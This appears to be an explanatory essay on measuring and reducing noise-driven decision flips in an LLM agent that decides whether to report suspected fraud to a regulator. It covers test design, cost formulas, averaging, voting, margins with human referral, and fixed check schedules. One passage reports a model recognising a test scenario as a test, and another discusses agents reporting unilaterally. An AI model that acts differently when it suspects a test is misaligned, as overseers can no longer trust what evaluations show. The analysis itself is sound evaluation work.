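1. Give an agent 1,000 files with realistic evidence and a simulated e-mail tool. Tell it to report if the probability of fraud is at least 0.90. Run every file twice with exactly the same input, and save both the estimate and the action.
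2. Choose the files with average estimates between about 0.82 and 0.98. Run each of these another 20 times, and use only the new runs to calculate its crossing probability, since a file may have been chosen because of an unusual first estimate.
3. Repeat the 20 runs with a reworded question, with the documents in a different order, and with a question about the probability of no fraud.
4. Add a document of known strength to some files, to compare the effect of real evidence with the effect of changes that shouldn't matter.
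5. For each run, compare what the agent did with what software would have done using the same estimate.

The first step measures the flip rate for the whole group. If the true rate is 23 in 1,000, a single test would usually find between 14 and 32. The first step also shows how many companies are near the cutoff, which is the least certain input in the estimate. The third step separates the effect of each change from the variation between repeated runs, as long as the tester compares disagreement between versions with disagreement between runs of the same version.

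The last step shows how many flips come from the estimate and how many from the model's choice to act on it. The second number could be large, since the medical agents with similar probabilities still reached different diagnoses.

The files should look like real accounts, with most companies innocent and no dramatic hints. Otherwise the agent may identify the scenario as a test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro explicitly did in 12 of 20 runs of another scenario by Lynch and colleagues.

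If about 80 files fall in the chosen range, the first three steps take about 8,400 runs per model. Jeong and colleagues paid about $600 for at least 6,000 runs on their scenarios, or at most ten cents each. At that price, the runs would cost less than $1,000 per model, though longer files or a more expensive model would cost more.

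## What a flip costs and how far it can be prevented

If an operator finds that 23 of 1,000 decisions change between two runs, they have to decide whether the changes are worth preventing. The changes mostly affect borderline companies, for which reporting and staying silent may be about equally good. If so, most flips do little harm.

### Why a flip near the cutoff may cost little

Suppose a missed fraud costs one unit and a false report costs nine. If the probability of fraud is p, reporting costs 9(1 − p) on average and not reporting costs p. These are equal at p = 0.90, so that is the right cutoff. At p = 0.88, reporting costs 1.08 and not reporting costs 0.88, so the wrong decision costs only 0.20 more than the right one. In general, if the two error costs sum to C (here 10) and the cutoff is τ, the wrong decision costs C × |p − τ| more than the right one.

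An error of size e in the estimates puts companies within e of the cutoff on the wrong side. If f is again the density of companies near the cutoff, these are a share f × e of all companies, and their average extra cost is C × e / 2. The product is Cfe²/2. Averaged over random noise with standard deviation σ, this gives

expected extra cost per company ≈ Cfσ² / 2.

If each percentage point contains five of the 1,000 companies, f is 0.5. With a σ of 0.04, noise then adds 0.004 units of loss per company, or 4 units in total. This equals the loss from four missed frauds and is less than half the loss from one false report. Even without noise, the roughly 50 companies with means above the cutoff would include two or three innocent ones, and reporting those would add more than 20 units of loss.

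The number of flips grows with σ, while their total cost grows with σ². Halving the noise leaves 11 flips with a total cost of 1 unit. An operator who cares only about expected cost will therefore stop reducing noise long before the flips disappear.

### Biased estimates and unequal treatment

This calculation assumes that the mean estimates are accurate, meaning that 88% of the companies with a mean of 0.88 are committing fraud. If every mean is too high by b, the total cost becomes Cf(σ² + b²)/2. In the same example, a bias of 0.10 adds 25 units to the cost, about six times as much as the noise adds.

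When companies are spread evenly around the cutoff, this bias doesn't make the noise itself more harmful. Noise leads the agent to report some companies just below the cutoff, but it also stops the agent from reporting some just above it that it should never have reported, so the two effects cancel.

An even spread is unlikely at a high cutoff, though. Suppose the number of companies per percentage point falls steadily from 15 at 0.80 to five at 0.90 and none at 0.95. Without noise, the agent would report 12 or 13 companies. With a σ of 0.04, it reports about 20, because noise moves more companies above the cutoff than below it. If the true probabilities are also 0.10 lower than the estimates, the loss from noise is about 12 units instead of 4. The operator can't determine which figure applies just by repeating requests, because repetition doesn't reveal this bias.

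A low average also doesn't show how the harm from flips is distributed among companies. If one company has a mean probability of 0.86 and another has 0.92, the agent reports only the first in about 5% of runs, although the evidence against the second is stronger. Xie and Alanwar cite several studies that treat decisions like these, which depend on arbitrary choices, as a fairness problem.

Any cutoff separates nearly identical cases, so even a noise-free agent would report a company at 0.901 and not one at 0.899. The agent's operator could at least tell the reported company that the evidence against it was slightly stronger. The operator couldn't give that explanation to a company that the agent reported because its delivery log came fourth in the prompt instead of second.

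The calculation also assumes that an agent that doesn't report now can't report later, but an agent that reviews its files every month can still report next month. If waiting does little harm and may bring better evidence, waiting at a probability of 0.90 is better than sending a report that nobody can withdraw, which is a reason to set a higher cutoff.

### How repeated checks become a bias towards reporting

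If a single check leads to a report with probability p, and the noise is independent between checks, the probability of at least one report in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a σ of 0.04 and a cutoff of 0.90, this gives:

| Mean estimate | One check | Five checks | 12 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 3% | 7% | 46% |
| 0.84 | 7% | 29% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 0.88 | 31% | 84% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

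The written cutoff stays at 0.90, but repeated checks lower the mean at which a company has an even chance of a report to about 0.84 after 12 checks and 0.80 after 100. If companies are spread evenly and the means are accurate, the loss is about 12 units with 12 checks, compared with 4 with a single check. So how much harm flips do depends on how often the agent checks.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem among people. If several well-meaning agents can each take an action alone, and each follows their own judgment, someone will take it more often than is best. The person who most overestimates the action's value decides for everyone. For the accounting agent, the month with the highest estimate plays the same role.

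*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item at less. The notice to the regulator would contain a similar overestimate. If the agent eventually reports a company with a mean estimate of 0.84, the estimate in the notice will average about 0.92.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that acting alone is a problem. It points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their remedy, a principle that discourages people from acting alone. People who disagree may know different things, and the one who acts may be right. But 12 runs of the same model on an unchanged file differ only by noise, so the run that leads to a report contains no evidence that the other 11 lacked.

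The table assumes independent noise, which is the worst case for repeated checks. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) works out what can be inferred about the truth from repeated yes/no answers. It avoids assuming independence because repeated prompts to one model may share systematic errors. If the agent always uses the same wording and document order, they affect a company's estimate the same way in every check. The next table keeps the total σ at 0.04 and changes only how much of the variance the checks share.

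| Company | No variance shared | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 0.88, five checks | 84% | 65% | 31% |
| Mean of 0.80, 100 checks | 46% | 17% | 0.6% |

If all the noise is shared between checks, every check of a company gives the same answer. The agent still reports 31% of companies with a mean of 0.88, but they are the same companies each time, so repeating the check would not reveal the error. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a different search order produces new errors, which give every company another chance of crossing the cutoff.

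### Averaging several runs

The simplest remedy is to run the model several times and compare the average with the cutoff. If the noise is independent across runs, averaging M runs divides its standard deviation by only √M, so flips fall by the same factor. The costs in the last column assume ten cents per run, the upper end of what Jeong and colleagues paid in their whistleblowing tests.

| Runs per company | σ of the average | Decisions that change, out of 1,000 | Cost of the noise, in missed frauds | Price of the runs |
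|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 23 | 4 | $100 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 11 | 1 | $400 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.25 | $1,600 |
| 64 | 0.005 | 3 | 0.06 | $6,400 |

Even on the cost argument, averaging is often worthwhile because runs are cheap. Going from four runs to 16 costs $1,200 and saves 0.75 units, so it pays for itself if a missed fraud costs more than $1,600. The operator can avoid most of that expense by rerunning only companies whose first estimate is between about 0.82 and 0.98. In this example, 16 new runs for each of the 80 companies in that range would cost $128.

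Two studies suggest how many times to run a model. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model rate one image 5,000 times and found that the spread of averages over N runs fell roughly as 1/√N. It settled on 50 runs because the spread barely fell beyond that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly reports diminishing returns beyond 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

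However, a nearly flat curve is a poor reason to stop adding runs, because the risk of a flip depends on the distance to the cutoff. With a σ of 0.04, the average of 50 runs has a standard deviation of 0.0057. The average for a company at 0.88 would cross the cutoff only about once in 5,000 attempts, but the average for a company at 0.895 would still cross it 19% of the time.

Zhu and Zhang (2026) give an extreme example in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They had a model rank partial solutions to arithmetic problems by how likely each was to be correct. They required a rank correlation of 0.90 between repeats, but the model reached only 0.40. They then simulated replacing each probability with the share of "correct" verdicts in up to 500 yes/no samples. Even at 748,000 calls, none of 500 simulated experiments passed. Many solutions had nearly identical probabilities, which left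 little difference to rank them by. In groups of four, the median gap between the two closest probabilities was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Separating a company from a cutoff is usually easier than that, because each company needs only one comparison and most are at least a percentage point away. But the simulation does show that averaging can't settle a case exactly at the cutoff. Its method of averaging yes/no answers can also take many more runs than averaging probabilities. If a model answers "yes" in 90% of runs, a single yes/no answer has a standard deviation of 0.30, so it takes 56 of them to match the precision of one written estimate with a standard deviation of 0.04. An agent that already gets probabilities should average those instead.

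### Voting on the decision

A developer can also have the agent decide in every run and follow the majority, but this method doesn't use how far each estimate is from the cutoff. In the earlier example, the estimates of 0.84, 0.96, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.89 average 0.90, so the agent reports if it uses the average. Only two of the five reach the cutoff, so it stays silent if it follows the majority. For a company with a mean estimate of 0.88, averaging five runs lowers the chance of a report from 31% to 13%, while a majority vote over five runs lowers it to 17%.

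Xie and Alanwar measured how much voting helps when several items share a prompt. They had five models grade every batch in nine orders and took the majority verdict for each item. They then compared two random ways of dividing the same items into batches.

| Orders in the vote | Flips that remain | If only order and position mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% | Not given |
| 5 | 60–69% | 54–58% |
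| 9 | 52–60% | 42–45% |

Voting over nine orders took nine times as much compute but left more than half of the flips in place, partly because each item kept the same neighbours. Averaging the models' probabilities over those orders was hardly any better, for the same reason, and left 49% to 60% of the flips.

Voting over new random batches also varies the other items graded alongside each item. The majority vote of 15 random batches still disagreed with single-item grading on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. The votes converged on the verdict the model typically gives in a batch, which often differs from its verdict when it grades the item alone.

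Single-item grading can still be wrong. Xie and Alanwar call it "no privileged context", and when the single-item grade differed from the majority grade across batches, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Grading items one at a time costs little more than batching if the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for instructions it has already processed. Compared with an uncached batch of 25, the extra cost per item is 6% of the full price of the instructions. This is negligible for an accounting agent whose files are much longer than its instructions.

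Voting over repeats of one fixed prompt has the same limit, because the votes don't show whether an equivalent prompt would produce a different majority. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 11 repeats were enough on average for their majority to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability, and 15 were enough for the least stable questions. But switching to an equivalent prompt template changed the majority verdict in 25% of the tested cases. That percentage is rough, since the study used only two small, older OpenAI models and tested templates on only ten questions.

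Majority voting may also make a wrong decision more consistent. If the model is right on a case in 40% of runs, the majority is wrong more often than a single run. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two answers per case, on cases with known outcomes, are enough to set limits on how much accuracy any number of votes could add. The share of right answers gives the average success probability, and the share of pairs with two right answers gives the average of its square. Together, these measure how much the success probability varies between cases. To apply this method to fraud, an operator would need settled cases. Without them, the operator can measure how much voting reduces flips but not whether it improves the decisions.

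### Contradictions that remain after averaging

Averaging over wordings doesn't remove persistent incoherence. In Potash's tests, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equally noisy, but more of Gemini's incoherence was persistent. Combining his estimates of the two parts gives the typical gap in log-odds between the direct and indirect estimates (as a root mean square) after averaging:

| Wordings averaged | GLM 5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
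|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Using twelve wordings reduces GLM's gap by almost two thirds and Gemini's by less than half. The difference between the models is uncertain, because the part of GLM's gap that persists could be as low as zero or as high as 0.25. But with a model that behaves as Gemini does in this table, the operator has to either choose one way of breaking up the question and keep to it, or send cases with a large gap to a person.

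The direction of the remaining error also differs by model. Averaged over all items, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave higher answers when asked directly than when asked indirectly, while Gemini gave lower ones. On items with verbal evidence and several linked claims, Gemini's direct answers were 0.32 lower than its indirect ones. An accounting agent that switched from Gemini to Haiku could therefore report more companies under one form of the question and fewer under the other.

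### Repeatable decisions can still be arbitrary

Engineers can try to prevent noise from random draws and rounding errors by making inference deterministic. This means using fixed decoding and always adding numbers in the same order, whatever other requests the server is handling. The same input should then always give the same output.

This helps the accounting agent by turning independent noise into shared noise, so checking an unchanged file 100 times gives the probability no more chances to cross the cutoff than checking it once. But the decision still depends on chance. If the agent's σ is 0.04, it will report about 31% of companies with a mean of 0.88, and which ones it reports will depend on details such as a seed, a file name or the position of a comma. Two companies with equivalent evidence but different names can still get different decisions, and each company will get the same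 decision every month.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of models for demographic bias, shows how much these two kinds of stability can differ. Rerunning the audit under different shuffles changed only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions. Most of these changes came from small base models (models not trained as assistants), and even there no rerun changed more than 4.2% of choices. But swapping the order of the answer options changed 38% to 73% of the same models' decisions. Making those models perfectly repeatable would have left nearly all of their instability.

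Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference can hide such problems. They report that models that seemed perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the researchers paraphrased or reordered it. They distinguish three kinds of stability: identical output, a stable distribution of outputs, and a stable meaning or result. Their broader claim that determinism harms reasoning and safety extends beyond probability cutoffs. They accept that identical output is valuable for debugging and audits, and a regulator trying to reconstruct why the agent sent a notice would have good reason to ask for it. The operator still has to measure stability with varied prompts, because repeating the same prompt on a deterministic model always gives a spread of zero.

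Determinism is also hard to achieve. Joshi and colleagues note that the calculations it requires slow a system down. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical ranking requests on two consecutive days, and only 78 of the rankings matched, although every technical detail the provider reported had stayed the same. Agreement within a single day was no better, and all four providers they tested had similar problems. These results overstate the risk to a single cutoff decision, because a ranking counted as a failure if any two of its ten items changed order. Individual pairs kept the same order 98.6% of the time. Running a model on their own server with batch-invariant software helped only while the server was quiet. When other requests arrived, disagreement rose 8.4-fold, back to about the level of the commercial services.

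### Averaging over wordings and opposite claims

An operator who can run the model ten times per company gains more from varying the prompt than from repeating it. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 across repeated runs and 0.04 across wordings. Averaging ten runs of one wording leaves a standard deviation of 0.041, almost all of it from the wording. Averaging one run of each of ten wordings reduces it to 0.016. The runs can also vary the order of the documents, provided that the order isn't itself evidence.

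The developer still chooses which wordings to include, and another set would give a slightly different average. Paleka and colleagues give an example of why the set has to stay fixed. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. If the software averages each question with its own paraphrase, the first gets about 0.55 and the second about 0.65. The two are still 0.10 apart because each was averaged with a different paraphrase. The developer should therefore use the same list of wordings for every company and not add one when a company's result looks surprising.

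Asking about both the claim and its negation cancels a bias toward one kind of answer. Zhu and Zhang used a related method with two labels, A and B. They asked every question twice, with A meaning "correct" the first time and "incorrect" the second, and averaged the two results in log-odds. This removed most of the label bias from the result, though the model itself remained biased. The median effect of the labels was 0.31 in log-odds. For a company whose averaged estimate is 0.90, an effect of that size would give 0.92 under one labelling and 0.87 under the other. In 5% of pairs the effect was at least 1.31, which would give the same company 0.97 and 0.71.

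The method works even if the preference differs from case to case, because the software averages the two results for each case separately. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a single labelling for each estimate, the median effect was +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones. Subtracting the same correction from every estimate would not have removed it. Averaging can still leave an error if swapping the labels doesn't exactly reverse their effect. The averaged result also isn't necessarily more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues found when they reconciled a model's answers.

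### A margin and its price

Even after averaging, some companies are too close to the cutoff to decide, so the agent can set a margin around it and refer the companies inside to a person. Suppose it reports on its own only when its estimate is 0.96 or higher, stays silent below 0.84, and refers everything in between. With five companies in each percentage point, it refers about 60 of the 1,000. A decision can then change from a report to silence only if one run reaches 0.96 and another falls below 0.84. With a σ of 0.04, that happens to about one company in every three rounds of 1,000.

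| Margin around 0.90 | Companies referred | Companies that change between report and silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23 |
| ±0.02 | 20 | 8 |
| ±0.04 | 40 | 2 |
| ±0.06 | 60 | 0.3 |

The noise still changes outcomes, but now at the two edges of the margin, where about 45 companies switch between an automatic decision and a referral. These switches are less serious because they determine only whether a person looks at the file. Whether the final decisions become more consistent depends on the reviewers, who may also disagree with one another.

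If the 60 reviews required by a margin of ±0.06 only removed the cost of the noise, they would save at most 4 units in total, so each would have to cost less than 7% of a missed fraud to be worthwhile. But a reviewer can also gather new evidence by calling the technicians or asking a customer whether anyone came. If a review always established the truth, it would save an average of about 0.75 units per referred company, ten times as much per company as removing the noise. Most of the margin's value therefore comes from the new evidence, and a reviewer who only judges whether the agent's summary sounds convincing adds little of it.

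The same reasoning suggests that the margin should extend further below the cutoff than above it. If a review costs 0.5 units and always finds the truth, it is worthwhile when a report and silence would each cost more than that, which happens at probabilities between 0.50 and about 0.94. Limited budgets and imperfect reviewers will narrow this range, but an operator with a few reviews to spare should generally use them on companies somewhat below the 0.90 cutoff.

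Averaging four runs per company can make the margin cheaper because it halves σ. A margin of ±0.03 then protects as well as ±0.06 did, with 30 referrals instead of 60. The 3,000 extra runs cost $300, or $10 for each review avoided, which is less than the cost of almost any review of a company's accounts.

These numbers are based on a bell curve, which may understate how often rare large changes occur. In Zhu and Zhang's repeated measurements, the median change in a probability was only 0.007, but 5% of the changes were 0.08 or more. Under a bell curve with the same median, the largest 5% would start at 0.02. A margin based on typical noise would miss some of the worst cases, so the operator should set its width from the largest changes seen in test files near the cutoff. Zhu and Zhang set their own requirements before measuring the noise. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their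 calls would have shown that the requirements could not be met.

### Fixing the number of checks in advance

Even with a margin, some companies will eventually pass the upper edge if every monthly estimate gets its own decision. With independent noise, a company at 0.90 has a 7% chance of reaching 0.96 in one check and a 56% chance of reaching it at least once in 12 checks.

A rule fixed in advance can prevent this. For example, the agent runs each file 12 times, averages the estimates, decides once, and doesn't reopen the file until new evidence arrives. A company at 0.88 then has a 4% chance of being reported, compared with 99% if any one of 12 separate checks is enough to trigger a report. Spreading the runs over several days guards against daily cycles in the model's answers but delays the decision slightly.

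The number of runs can vary between cases as long as the stopping rule doesn't favour one decision. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* recommends sampling until an estimate settles, which can save money on clear cases. An agent that stops as soon as its average reaches 0.90 would bring back the bias toward reporting. Even though it averages its estimates, it would have a 31% chance of reporting a company at 0.88 after the first run alone.

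Real files often change every month, so the agent may have a legitimate reason to check each time. The operator can average several runs at each review to make every check less noisy, or raise the cutoff. To keep the chance of a report over 12 independent checks at 31% for the company at 0.88, the cutoff has to be about 0.955. With that cutoff, a company at 0.92 would still have a 92% chance of a report within the year, but only a 19% chance if all the noise is shared between checks. The operator therefore has to know how much of the noise is shared before choosing to raise the cutoff.

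The rule also has to cover the people who run the agent. A manager who reruns the review whenever the agent doesn't report a company they distrust makes a report on that company more likely, even if every run follows the written cutoff. A log of every run, including those that produced no report, would let an auditor see how many runs came before the one that did.
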